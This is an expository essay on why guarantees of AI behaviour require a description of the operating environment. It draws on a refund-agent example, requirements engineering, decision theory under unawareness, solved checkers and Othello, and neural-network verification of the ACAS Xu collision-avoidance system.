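# Why guarantees about AI behaviour depend on describing the operating environment

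## What a guarantee of aligned behaviour says

AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend. Developers learn most of what they know about a system's behaviour by setting it tasks, reading what it produces and correcting what they dislike. For some uses, a good record is not enough. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass strict safety certification, and in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of comparably critical AI systems should have to meet similar requirements. They ask for a guarantee, which is a claim, supported by a proof or a statistical argument, that a system meets a specification of its behaviour in every situation in a stated set, or fails with at most a stated probability.

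A guarantee of aligned behaviour requires a definition of "aligned". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that the target may be an instruction, an intention, a preference, an interest or a value. Großmann also warns against inferring the intention from the result, since almost anyone can call a harm unintended once it has happened. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, its users might well have called that aligned given what was known then, yet a test based on consequences could classify the same system as misaligned decades later. Defining aligned behaviour as behaviour that meets a specification of what people intend, written in advance, avoids this problem. Großmann doubts that human values in general can supply such a target, but grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are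 achievable under restricted conditions. Those conditions deserve as much attention as the objective, because a system has to meet even a very narrow objective in a particular environment.

An online shop might let an AI agent handle refunds under the rule that it must never refund more than the customer paid. In the simplest version, version A, the agent reads only a form. The form offers 20 reasons for the return, 3 membership levels, 366 dates, 10,000 price steps and one yes/no field for whether the customer has opened the parcel. That makes 20 × 3 × 366 × 10,000 × 2 = 439,200,000 possible forms. A computer that tries 1,000 forms a second can try them all in about five days.

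### Three forms of guarantee

Write f for the agent, x for an input and f(x) for what the agent does with it. Let φ(x, f(x)) stand for the statement that this is acceptable. For version A, φ holds when the refund is no larger than the price on the form. A worst-case guarantee then has the form

∀x ∈ D: φ(x, f(x))

or in words, for every input in the set D, the agent's response is acceptable. The shop can let D be the whole input space, meaning every input the system could receive, and the five-day run is then a complete proof. This assumes that the agent always gives the same answer to the same form. Many AI systems choose their answers partly at random, and for such an agent the check would have to cover every answer it might give.

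A probabilistic guarantee puts a limit on how often things go wrong:

Pr[φ(x, f(x)) is false] ≤ e, where x ∼ P

Here P is a probability distribution, which assigns to each input the chance that it turns up, and e is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. With e = 0.0001, the shop should expect no more than one bad refund in 10,000 requests. The shop needs this to hold for the deployment distribution, the probabilities with which different requests arise in real use, but it usually has only a sample from the past. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. The car probably fails less than once in a million miles in the same operating domain. But human drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, and the estimate may then no longer hold, even though the car hasn't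 changed.

In a closed-loop guarantee, the system's own actions affect what it meets next:

Reach(f, E) ∩ Bad = ∅

E is a model of how the environment behaves and responds, Reach(f, E) is the set of states that the agent and this environment can get into together, and Bad is the set of states that must never occur. The formula means that the two sets have nothing in common. Even a guarantee about refunds needs this form. Suppose a customer who paid 100 euros submits two forms for the same order and receives 60 euros for each. φ holds both times because each refund is below the price on its form, but the shop has paid out 20 euros too much. To rule this out, the shop needs a state (the running total for each order) and a model of what customers may do after a first refund. Dalrymple and colleagues call such a model a world model. They distinguish it from the safety specification, which defines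 the acceptable effects, and from the verifier, which checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the model. They also ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and include too many possibilities rather than too few.

D, P and E all describe the operating environment, which is everything outside the system that supplies its inputs or that its actions change, including people and other AI systems. Without one of them the formula is incomplete, and "the agent never refunds too much" cannot yet be proved or refuted. A guarantee "for every input whatsoever" still specifies D, as the whole input space, and φ can then only compare the agent's output with what the input contains. The shop can therefore lose money because the price on the form is wrong, even though the guarantee holds.

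### What counts as wrong, and where

Each formula contains a behaviour specification and a separate environment description. The behaviour specification (φ, or the set Bad) defines what the system must or must not do. The environment description (D, P or E) defines which situations can occur and, where needed, how often they occur and how the environment responds to actions. People often call both "the specification", which hides the fact that either can be adequate while the other is missing.

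In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith describes a program whose environment is completely specified but whose behaviour is poorly specified. The program takes a whole number and must return two numbers whose product is that number. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. If the programmer forbids 1 as an answer, the program can still return −1 and −14. Version A of the refund agent has the same weakness, because an agent that refuses every refund passes on all 439,200,000 forms. If the shop adds that the agent must treat customers fairly, it can run every form but cannot mark the answers until somebody defines "fair".

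The opposite case is a clear standard with no account of where it applies. Smith imagines ordering refrigerators from a supplier under a contract that requires an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees. One customer puts a running toaster inside and complains about the heat. Another runs the refrigerator upside down, or unplugs it. Most people would blame the use and not the refrigerator, but the contract doesn't describe how the refrigerator will be used. Smith argues that whoever specifies the appliance also has to model the part of the world around it. Similarly, if the shop connects the refund agent to the open internet, the rule about overpayment is just as clear as before, but the shop no longer knows the situations in which the rule has to hold.

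### The machine and the world

Software engineers worked out the relation between these two pieces of writing well before the present interest in AI. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, starts from the distinction between the machine, which is the computer as the developers program it, and the environment, which is the part of the world where the machine's effects appear and where people judge them. A requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. An environment assertion E is something true of the environment whatever the machine does. A specification S covers only the interface, the events and states that machine and environment share. The developers have succeeded when

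E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows by logic from E and S with no further knowledge of the world. Pamela Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, put the priority bluntly: for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

In Jackson's lift example, the customer wants the car to stop at the floor, but the program cannot observe the car. It can only switch the motor and read a sensor, so the result also depends on two facts about the environment. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If worn brakes let the car travel 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches too high, even though the program still meets its specification.

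A second example, the zoo turnstile in Jackson and Zave (1995), *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, closely resembles the refund rule. Entries must never exceed payments. The controlling computer detects coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it receives no signal when a visitor enters. It can still enforce the requirement because the turnstile needs a separate push for each entry and can't be pushed while locked. A program that locks the barrier whenever the number of pushes reaches the number of coins therefore keeps entries from exceeding payments, as long as it locks quickly enough. A child who climbs over the barrier breaks the requirement even if the program has no fault.

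An Airbus A320 had a serious incident while landing at Warsaw on a rainy day. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde suggests that the designers of its braking logic may have relied on a false belief that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. On a wet runway, a plane can slide without its wheels turning. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies the same analysis to machine learning and likewise concludes that a system can fail its requirement even though its specification looks correct, because the assumptions about its surroundings were incomplete or are no longer true.

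On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith drew the most general conclusion from cases like this, which is that every program relies on a model that leaves out parts of the world, but acts in the world itself. A proof of correctness shows that the program agrees with a specification written in the terms of that model, so it cannot show that the model agrees with the world. Smith saw no reason to think that proving the 1960 system correct would have led its designers to notice that they had left out the moon.

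Smith inferred that proving such systems correct would not let anyone sleep more easily, which Peter Ladkin called a drastic conclusion. It goes further than the argument supports, because a proof removes one source of failure, and Smith grants that trying to find one forces designers to spell out their model, which exposes many mistakes. The argument does establish that the proof is conditional on E, and someone has to find out by other means whether E is true.

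The terms used in E also need careful definition. Jackson observes that the interface is the only part of the environment that engineers have already made precise. People can argue over whether one car "hit" another, but not over whether a user hit a particular key. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel showed a valve as shut while it was open. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and nobody had defined what "shut" referred to. The shop's word "paid" could cause a similar problem if nobody specifies whether it includes a gift voucher or a card payment that the bank later reversed.

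For version A, R is that no customer gets back more than they paid. S is that the refund on each form does not exceed the price field, and the five-day run proves this. E must include at least the assumptions that the price field matches the payment and that each order leads to one form. The run cannot test either assumption, because no form shows whether the customer has sent in another one.

### Versions B and C of the refund agent

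In version B the agent reads whatever customers write. The shop could still let D be every possible message up to some length, which is easy to state, but no computer could test them all. It could instead let D be last year's messages, which it can test one by one, but these leave out whatever customers write next. The shop wants D to be the messages customers will actually send, and it has no rule that separates those from the rest. The behaviour specification also becomes harder to apply. A message may contain a false claim about the price, so φ has to refer to the shop's order records, and E has to include a statement that those records are right. The shop can shrink the problem by placing a checker between the agent and the payment system, much as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* for agents that spend money. D would then be the set of payment orders,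 which is far easier to describe than the set of messages, though the guarantee would cover only payments and not what the agent writes to customers.

Version C also browses the web and sends email. A set of single inputs can no longer describe its environment, because the page the agent reads next depends on which link it followed, and an email may change what a person does. The shop would need the closed-loop form, with an E that covers websites, the people who answer the emails and any AI agents that answer for them. The rule also needs rewording, because the agent could lose the shop money without issuing a refund itself, for example by promising a customer 150 euros by email for a purchase of 100, or by persuading a colleague in accounts to make the transfer. The shop could name a smaller environment, such as 50 approved sites and email only to customers with an open order, but other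 people write those sites and replies and can change them after the shop has finished its proof. Version C works in an open environment, where kinds of situations that nobody has listed can occur.

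## What it takes to describe an operating environment

A few pages of rules describe everything that can happen on a chess program's board, but the shop cannot write down the environment of version C. An environment is specifiable if someone can describe it well enough for the guarantee in question. This depends on five conditions (membership, relevance, probability, response and stability), and an environment can meet some of them and fail others.

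### The five conditions

Membership holds when a procedure can check whether any given situation belongs to the set D. Nobody has to list everything in the set. One line of code can check whether a message has at most 2,000 characters, although no one could write out all such messages. No such procedure exists for "the messages customers will actually send".

Relevance concerns the terms of the description. Every description leaves things out, so many different situations share the same one. This does no harm as long as they also share the same verdict. Write d(s) for the description of a situation s, and φ(s, a) for the statement that action a is acceptable in s. Relevance requires that for all situations s and t and every action a

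d(s) = d(t) ⇒ (φ(s, a) ⇔ φ(t, a))

If an action is acceptable in one situation but not in another, the description must distinguish the two. The form in version A doesn't do this for the requirement that no customer gets back more than they paid, because a first and a second request for the same order can look identical on it.

Probabilities can describe an operating environment when someone knows how often its situations arise or can draw a fair sample of them. With dice or shuffled cards, the odds follow from the rules. A shop's old messages, however, are a fair sample of the messages it has already received, not necessarily of those it will receive.

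The Response condition holds when the description gives, for every state and every action of the system, a set of possible next states that always includes the one that actually occurs. The description doesn't have to predict which one that will be. In Jackson and Zave's zoo example, it was enough to know that no visitor can push a locked turnstile. The description must also allow for how people and other AI systems might react.

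Stability means that the description is true when the system goes into use and stays true for as long as the guarantee runs, even if the system itself changes the environment. Suppose the refund agent overpays on 1 in 1,000 claims of damage and on 1 in 100,000 other requests. If 2% of requests claim damage, it overpays on about 3 requests in 100,000. Word then spreads that the agent accepts any claim of damage, and the share rises to 20%. The agent now overpays on about 21 requests in 100,000, which is above the shop's limit of 1 in 10,000, although every message is still of a familiar kind. Such effects are called performative, after work by Perdomo and colleagues (2020) on predictions that change what they predict. Großmann extends the idea to the preferences and values by which people later judge an AI system, since the system may shift those too. A generous refund agent could change both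 what customers write and what they regard as fair.

The three forms of guarantee need different conditions. A worst-case guarantee needs membership and relevance, and it needs stability only in the sense that nothing outside D turns up. A probabilistic guarantee needs relevance, probability and a stricter kind of stability, because a change in how often situations occur can break the guarantee even if no new situation arises. It does not need membership, since the shop can test its agent on a random sample of messages without a rule for which messages are possible. A closed-loop guarantee needs membership, relevance, response and stability, and also probability if it permits occasional failures.

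The same environment can therefore be specified well enough for one guarantee but not for another. If a checker sits in front of the payment system, the customers in version B can be specified well enough to guarantee that the agent never orders a payment above the recorded price, but not that it never turns away an honest customer, because an honest and a dishonest customer can send the same message.

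### Finite, large and unpredictable environments

Whether an environment is finite does not determine whether it can be specified. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) lists things a person might be uncertain about, including the endless sequence of heads and tails from a coin that lasts forever. Savage describes this environment in one sentence, though it has infinitely many states. The set of all web pages below a certain size is finite, but this doesn't help the shop work out what a page will lead people to do.

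A guarantee can be impossible to work out in practice even when the environment can be described. Savage thought it beyond human power to play chess by comparing every possible plan in advance. The economist Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, holds that a game "almost by definition" has the sort of limited world Savage's theory needs. They are talking about different tasks, since describing chess takes a few pages, but calculating what follows from the description may take more computing than anyone has.

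An environment can be unpredictable and still have a complete description, as poker does. In two-player Texas hold'em, a player who has looked at their own two cards knows that the opponent holds one of 1,225 possible two-card hands, all equally likely before the betting starts. The player does not know which hand it is or whether the opponent will bluff, but the rules specify every bet the opponent can make.

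An environment that nobody can describe is hard to distinguish from one that nobody has described yet. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the bowls became breeding grounds for the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) uses this as an example of actions and consequences that people already know about but only later discover are linked. The doctors knew about bowls, mosquitoes and fever, but not how they were connected. A later generation added that link to the description and eradicated the disease there. There was a similar gap in the description behind the missile-warning radar at Thule, which mistook the rising moon for an attack. Better research would have filled the gap in both cases, but the people who relied on the incomplete description had no sign that anything was missing.

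Sometimes the problem is in the behaviour specification. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) discusses a medical system that has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Even if the system could predict every outcome perfectly, it would still need to know which outcome counts as less harmful, and a fuller description of the hospital would not help. Young also argues that no specification can ever capture harm completely, because the information it carries about harm is always less than the total uncertainty about harm. However, the proof sketch assumes that harm contains information missing from the specification because harm is external to it, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. Overpayment is also external to the shop's rule, yet the rule defines overpayment exactly after the shop has said what "paid" means. The triage case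 does not depend on the theorem, and it shows a limit on what anyone can check about the environment, because nobody can test whether a description is relevant until somebody has defined the harm.

### Small worlds

Savage defined a state of the world as a description that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten, so there are two states. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage doubles the number of states to four. He believed that this works for any such doubt. A description can therefore cover every uncertainty that somebody can put as a question, but it gets longer as it covers more of them.

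Savage considered taking the entire past, present and future of the universe as the world for all purposes, but rejected the idea because such a world is vague. He suspected that nobody could remove the vagueness without losing the universality, though he based this on "some mathematical and philosophical experience" and gave no proof. He recommended small worlds instead, each made for one decision. A small world ignores some distinctions but keeps all the possibilities. For example, if only one egg in a dozen is brown, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of the small world that covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the dozen, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten.

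Savage could not give a rule for choosing small worlds, or a usable test of whether a given one is adequate. He imagined a man called Jones who chooses between lottery tickets that may win him a sedan, a convertible or a thousand dollars. Jones need only consider which ticket wins which prize, provided that the value of a car to him doesn't depend on the numbers drawn. This is obvious with a lottery, but in general Savage could check the corresponding condition only by going back to the large world that the small one was supposed to replace. He thought the danger of being misled was remote, but called the lack of a criterion "ground for caution".

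Savage's remarks about chess and picnics concern the effort involved. The lack of a criterion for what is relevant is a more serious problem for guarantees. Engineers may well find an adequate small world, but on his account they cannot prove from inside it that it is adequate.

Savage only touched on what later writers call a "large world." *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) describes a small world as one whose structure is fully known, and a large world as one in which people do not know or anticipate everything that might matter. Binmore adds that Savage's theory assumes a person who has thought through every piece of information that could arrive, and so never has to revise the list of states. Scientists cannot do this. Nobody would say, for example, that Newton should have considered that speeds close to that of light might not simply add up.

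Binmore proposes replacing single probabilities with a lower and an upper limit just after such a surprise. For example, if an urn contains 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion, the probability of drawing a white ball is between 0 and 2/3. If drawing a white ball represented a failure, a safety engineer could truthfully guarantee that the probability of failure is at most 2/3, but that guarantee would be too weak to get a system certified.

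### The qualification problem

*Circumscription*, McCarthy's 1980 paper on common-sense reasoning by computers, begins with the problem of stating when someone can use a rowboat to cross a river. The oars and rowlocks must be present, they must be unbroken, and they must fit each other. However long the list of requirements becomes, someone can think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

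McCarthy illustrates it with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A standard way to describe the state is to count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, which gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. One solution gets from 331, with everyone and the boat on the starting bank, to 000 in 11 crossings. McCarthy then imagines a listener who proposes walking half a mile to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When told that there are no bridges, the listener suggests a helicopter. When shown the solution, the listener objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

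McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for assuming that nothing prevents the boat from crossing the river except what follows from the known facts. The assumption is safe in a puzzle, because by convention nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or common sense implies. At a real river it is a guess, and one new fact, such as a leak, can overturn it. Adding premises to an ordinary proof never invalidates its conclusion, but a proof that a real boat can cross is valid only if it keeps "nothing else prevents the crossing" as a premise. Read literally, "a tool works unless something prevents it" conveys no information, as McCarthy concedes, and the same is true of "the agent is safe unless something unexpected happens".

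McCarthy's example supports the conclusion that no amount of work on the list of qualifications would show that it is complete. This is a stronger point than his remark about an "impractical and implausible number" of qualifications, which sounds like a complaint about the effort of listing them. The 32 combinations are complete because the person who sets the puzzle has the authority to say what exists, and the shop has the same authority over the fields on its form. Where nobody has that authority, any claim about what belongs on the list rests on a conjecture.

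McCarthy also rejected the suggestion that one could give the bridge a low probability, arguing that people do not even have a list of such possibilities to assign probabilities to. This is convincing for a single strange situation. However, a ferry company with records of 100,000 crossings can count how many failed for any reason, without listing the reasons. Its estimate then depends on probability and stability, and does not require a complete list of causes.

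### Unawareness

Savage's cook at least knew what to ask. Columbus, another of Karni and Vierø's examples, could consider shipwreck, turning back and reaching India, but could not have included a new continent among the possible outcomes. Economists call this unawareness. Karni and Vierø attribute it to the limits of a person's language rather than their ability to reason.

Karni and Vierø build states out of actions and consequences, so that each state specifies which consequence each action would have. With two medicines that can each succeed or fail, there are 2² = 4 states. Their later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), adds a consequence x that means "none of the above", for instance a side effect no one has thought of. This gives 3² = 9 states, five of which contain x. The description of an open environment is now complete for membership, because by construction nothing can fall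 outside the nine states. But x has no content until somebody discovers what it is. Karni and Vierø therefore don't allow a bet that pays out x in the four states without unknown effects, because no one could say what the winner should receive. Similarly, the description fails on relevance for a safety engineer, because the unknown side effect could be a dry mouth or liver failure.

A catch-all can still be useful if someone can limit its probability. The chance of a violation is at most the chance of a violation in a listed situation plus the chance of meeting an unlisted one. If the shop's agent goes wrong in listed situations in 0.01% of cases, and 1% of cases are unlisted, the limit is 1.01%, nearly all of it from situations the shop knows nothing about. In Karni and Vierø's model, the probability of x is a person's own belief, which an observer infers from that person's choices. It may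 fall with each discovery, as it did while explorers mapped the Earth, or rise, as it did when the structure of DNA raised new questions. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, point out that people learn where surprises are more and less likely, which gives such estimates some basis, though a much weaker one than a random sample.

A discovery can also change the probabilities of familiar situations. In Karni and Vierø's model, the old possibilities keep their relative odds when a new one appears, a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson reject it as a general rule because a new possibility may affect any of a person's beliefs, as a review of their book explains (*Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, Beyond Uncertainty*). For example, if the shop learns that people can generate convincing photos of broken crockery, it has to reconsider every damage claim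 it used to believe.

Other models get results by assuming something about the unknown. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent who knows that its beliefs may be incomplete assigns a single value to learning something unforeseeable, and finds that prospect attractive only when the options it knows look poor. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) analyses a learning program that adds new states to its list as it reaches them. The analysis assumes that, with high probability, an unknown state is worth no more than the average known one. That may be reasonable for exploration, where the worst result is a missed opportunity. In a safety argument, the corresponding assumption would be that unknown situations are no more dangerous than familiar ones, which is the point a critic would dispute.

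None of this proves that some environments are indescribable. Karni and Vierø assume that there may be unimaginable consequences and work out how a person should choose. A theorem by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) doesn't prove it either, because it is about modelling a person who is unaware of something, and someone else may be able to describe that person's environment. Many took the theorem to show that standard lists of states cannot represent unawareness at all. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes that reading and finds that such lists can handle at least two of three notions of awareness.

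### Six systems compared

Each row of the table names a system together with a requirement, because the answers would change with the requirement.

| System and requirement | Membership | Relevance | Probability | Response | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program: never loses from a given position | Yes: the rules decide which positions can arise | Yes: the rules define checkmate by the position | Not needed: the claim covers every line of play | Yes: the opponent must make a legal move | Yes: the rules stay fixed during the game |
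| Poker program: average loss stays below a limit | Yes: the rules fix all deals and bets | Yes: losses are counted in chips | Yes for the cards; the opponent's habits are unknown | Yes: the opponent can only fold, check, call, bet or raise | Yes: opponents adapt, but only within the rules |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance controller: keeps two aircraft a set distance apart | Mostly: ranges of position and speed define the set | Yes: the description contains the distance | Partly: past flight tracks serve as a sample | Partly: physics limits the aircraft, but pilots may ignore advice | Partly: new types of aircraft fly differently |
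| Robotaxi in one city: never causes a crash | Partly: area and weather are checkable, objects on the road less so | Partly: contact is easy to define, causing it is harder | Partly: driving records contain few rare events | Partly: road users can break traffic law | Partly: streets, vehicles and driving habits change |
| Chat assistant: never helps anyone do serious harm | Yes for texts of limited length, no for the people behind them | No: a nurse and a poisoner can send the same question | Partly: logs are a sample of past use | No: no model covers what readers do with an answer | No: users learn which wordings work and share them |
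| Web-browsing agent: never costs its user money without permission | No: new kinds of sites and services keep appearing | Partly: payments leave a record, careless promises may not | Partly: logs cover past tasks, but attackers choose pages on purpose | No: sites, people and other agents react in unmodelled ways | No: other people can rewrite any page at any time |

The chat assistant has a clearer input space than the robotaxi, because its developers can state exactly which texts it might receive, but its environment description is worse, because the harm depends on facts that are not in the text. The collision-avoidance controller has a good environment description because its inputs measure the quantities that define a collision. Operators can improve some of the entries by restricting use, as robotaxi companies do when they limit a service to certain streets and weather. The "yes" for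 chess applies only to the game. If a robot arm moves the pieces and must never hurt anyone, the environment description must also cover the players' fingers.

### Is an open environment indescribable in principle?

It may be impossible, on any budget, to produce a description of an operating environment that stays true. The best argument for this has three premises. People keep inventing things that today's descriptions have no words for. Opponents look for situations that a description leaves out. And the system changes its surroundings by acting, so even a description that was complete on the first day goes out of date as the system is used.

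An example from Großmann supports the premise about new things. An AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related binding interaction, and the same help could now be used to make a weapon. No description written before the pathogen appeared could have mentioned it. But a description can cover a thing without mentioning it. An unfamiliar electric vehicle is still an object with a size and a speed, and an order from a payment service founded next year still contains an amount. The philosopher de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that becoming aware of something new means drawing finer distinctions. On that view, the new thing already belonged to one of the old categories, much as Savage's small worlds include every possibility but ignore some differences.

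Describing an environment in existing, coarse categories works when people can define the harm in those terms. A car that must not hit any object doesn't need a name for the object. But coarse categories can't separate a protein made as a medicine from one made as a weapon, because "improves how a protein binds" describes both. Any new thing fits some coarse category, but the category doesn't help when the harm depends on a new distinction that it leaves out.

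The premise about opponents is weaker on its own. Chess players also choose the most awkward moves they can find, and a worst-case guarantee covers all of those moves, however unlikely. Unlike a chess player, who cannot add a piece, the owner of a website can add a feature that no one has seen before. So opponents make gaps in a description more dangerous, but they do not make the environment indescribable. A situation that would almost never arise by chance will arise as soon as someone benefits from it, which also undermines any estimate of how rare the unlisted situations are.

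A description of the environment can include how it depends on the system, provided that somebody understands how the system influences it. A thermostat changes the temperature it will measure next, and engineers can describe the process exactly because heat in a room follows known laws. The closed-loop form of guarantee exists for such cases. A shop with a refund agent has no such law to put into a proof about what a million customers will learn from the agent and tell each other. The shop could still slow this learning down by letting the agent serve a few customers at first and measuring again before each expansion, which would give it a series of short guarantees instead of one long one.

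The argument also cannot succeed as it stands because a description can be true of every environment and still support almost no guarantees. Anyone can write such a description by saying that anything may happen next. Dalrymple and colleagues asked that a world model include too many possibilities rather than too few, and this one includes them all. But if anything may happen, the states in Bad may occur whatever the system does, and the guarantee fails. The guarantee can hold only where the system's own output determines whether the requirement is met. For example, a checker that blocks every payment order above the recorded price works whatever customers write and whatever anyone invents, as long as the checker and the records stay intact. To guarantee that "the agent never costs the shop money", the shop would need a description broad enough to stay true and narrow enough to exclude the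 losses, and nobody knows how to write one for version C.

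## Games and small control tasks, where the description is complete

In checkers (8 × 8 draughts), the rules supply everything a guarantee has to assume about the environment. They fix the starting position, the legal moves in every position, and which positions are won, lost or drawn. The opponent can only make legal moves. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) used this description to prove that a program can play either colour and never lose, and that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

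### Solving checkers and Othello

The checkers result has the closed-loop form Reach(f, E) ∩ Bad = ∅, where f is the program's strategy, E allows every legal reply and Bad is the set of lost positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Checking them all at 1,000 a second, the rate that was enough for the shop's refund forms, would take about 16 billion years.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead worked from both ends of the game. They first listed every position with one piece on the board, where the winner is obvious. From every two-piece position, they followed the possible moves until they reached a one-piece position or a repeated position, which is a draw. They continued up to ten pieces, building a database with the exact result of 39 trillion positions. Meanwhile, a second group of programs searched forward from the start of the game until each line of play reached the database.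 This happens fairly soon because captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces leave the board quickly.

The forward search could skip most of the game because a strategy needs only one good answer to each of the opponent's moves. Suppose Black opens by moving from square 9 to square 13, which leaves White seven possible replies. The researchers had to deal with all seven to show that this opening doesn't lose for Black, but to show that it doesn't win, they needed only one reply that gives White at least a draw, and moving from 22 to 17 is one. Because the search could skip moves in this way throughout the game, it covered only about 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million in the game.

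Game researchers call this a weak solution. It covers every position that can arise from the normal start while the program follows its strategy, whatever the opponent does. A strong solution would give the result of all 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The difference matters in tournaments, where players choose the first three moves at random because they find the normal start boring. Schaeffer and colleagues found that one of the three-move openings they analysed is lost for Black. A program that plays Black from that opening can lose to a perfect opponent. The rules are the same and the theorem is still true, but it covers only play from the normal start.

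*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) did the same for Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions and is also a draw. Takizawa used an existing program, Edax, to estimate the result of nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares. He then picked 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. To prove those estimates, Edax solved about 1.5 billion later positions with 36 empty squares. Whenever an exact result differed from an estimate, Takizawa's program worked out which further positions to solve.

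Much of the computing time went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. A strong player would have skipped them and would nearly always have been right. Takizawa had to include them to claim a proof, and he suspected that Edax's estimates can be badly wrong in positions that seldom occur in real games.

Both proofs also depend on the computers having worked properly. Takizawa mostly used memory that corrects its own errors, and the checkers team verified its results and repeated some of the computations independently. Both argued that a stray error would be very unlikely to change the final result, which is a sensible but probabilistic argument.

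### A collision-avoidance controller with five inputs

A few control tasks can be described almost as completely as games, because their inputs are a handful of measurements with known limits. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers built a prototype that uses neural networks, and in *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues used a solver of the same name to check properties of those networks.

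Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses among 45 networks according to its previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

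One of the ten properties concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and approaching. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction to the aircraft. Both are flying at more than 950 feet per second. For every input within these ranges, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the system has to advise a turn. The set D contains infinitely many inputs, but a few numbers describe it exactly, and anyone can check whether a given encounter belongs to it.

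### How a solver splits the cases

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons in six layers. A neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes on max(0, z), a function called ReLU. It is therefore either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of z. Once every neuron's state is known, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off.

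A toy network with two neurons shows how a solver deals with this. It has one input x between 0 and 10, and it computes

h₁ = max(0, x − 4), h₂ = max(0, 6 − x), y = h₁ + h₂

The task is to prove that y is always at least 1. The direct method is to go through all four combinations:

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | x from 0 to 4 | y = 6 − x, at least 2 |
| on | on | x from 4 to 6 | y = 2 |
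| on | off | x from 6 to 10 | y = x − 4, at least 2 |
| off | off | none, since x would have to be at most 4 and at least 6 | none |

The number of combinations doubles with every neuron, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to the method. Reluplex postpones the splitting. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it looks for a counterexample while letting neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations. In the toy network, it might start with x = 5, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0, so that y = 0. This breaks the rule, because h₁ should be 1 when x is 5. Correcting h₁ raises y to 1, which removes the counterexample. If the solver changes x to 4 instead, h₂ should be 2, and the counterexample fails again. The solver splits a neuron into its two cases only when such repairs don't determine whether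 a counterexample exists, and it can often ignore many neurons altogether.

The best current tools start by computing bounds. A ReLU neuron's output is never smaller than its input, so h₁ ≥ x − 4 and h₂ ≥ 6 − x. Adding the two gives y ≥ 2 without splitting the problem into cases. In a real network, such bounds are often too loose to prove the property. The tool then uses a method called branch and bound, which either cuts an input's range in half or treats a neuron's on and off cases separately, and computes tighter bounds for each part.

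The original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The usual set now has 186 problems, because four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 in that year's round of the annual competition for verification tools, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. A deliberately simple tool that computes bounds but never splits a problem into smaller ones solved 92.

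Of the 186 properties, 139 are true and 47 are false. For each false one, the tools produced a specific encounter in which the network breaks the property, so engineers can examine the failure.

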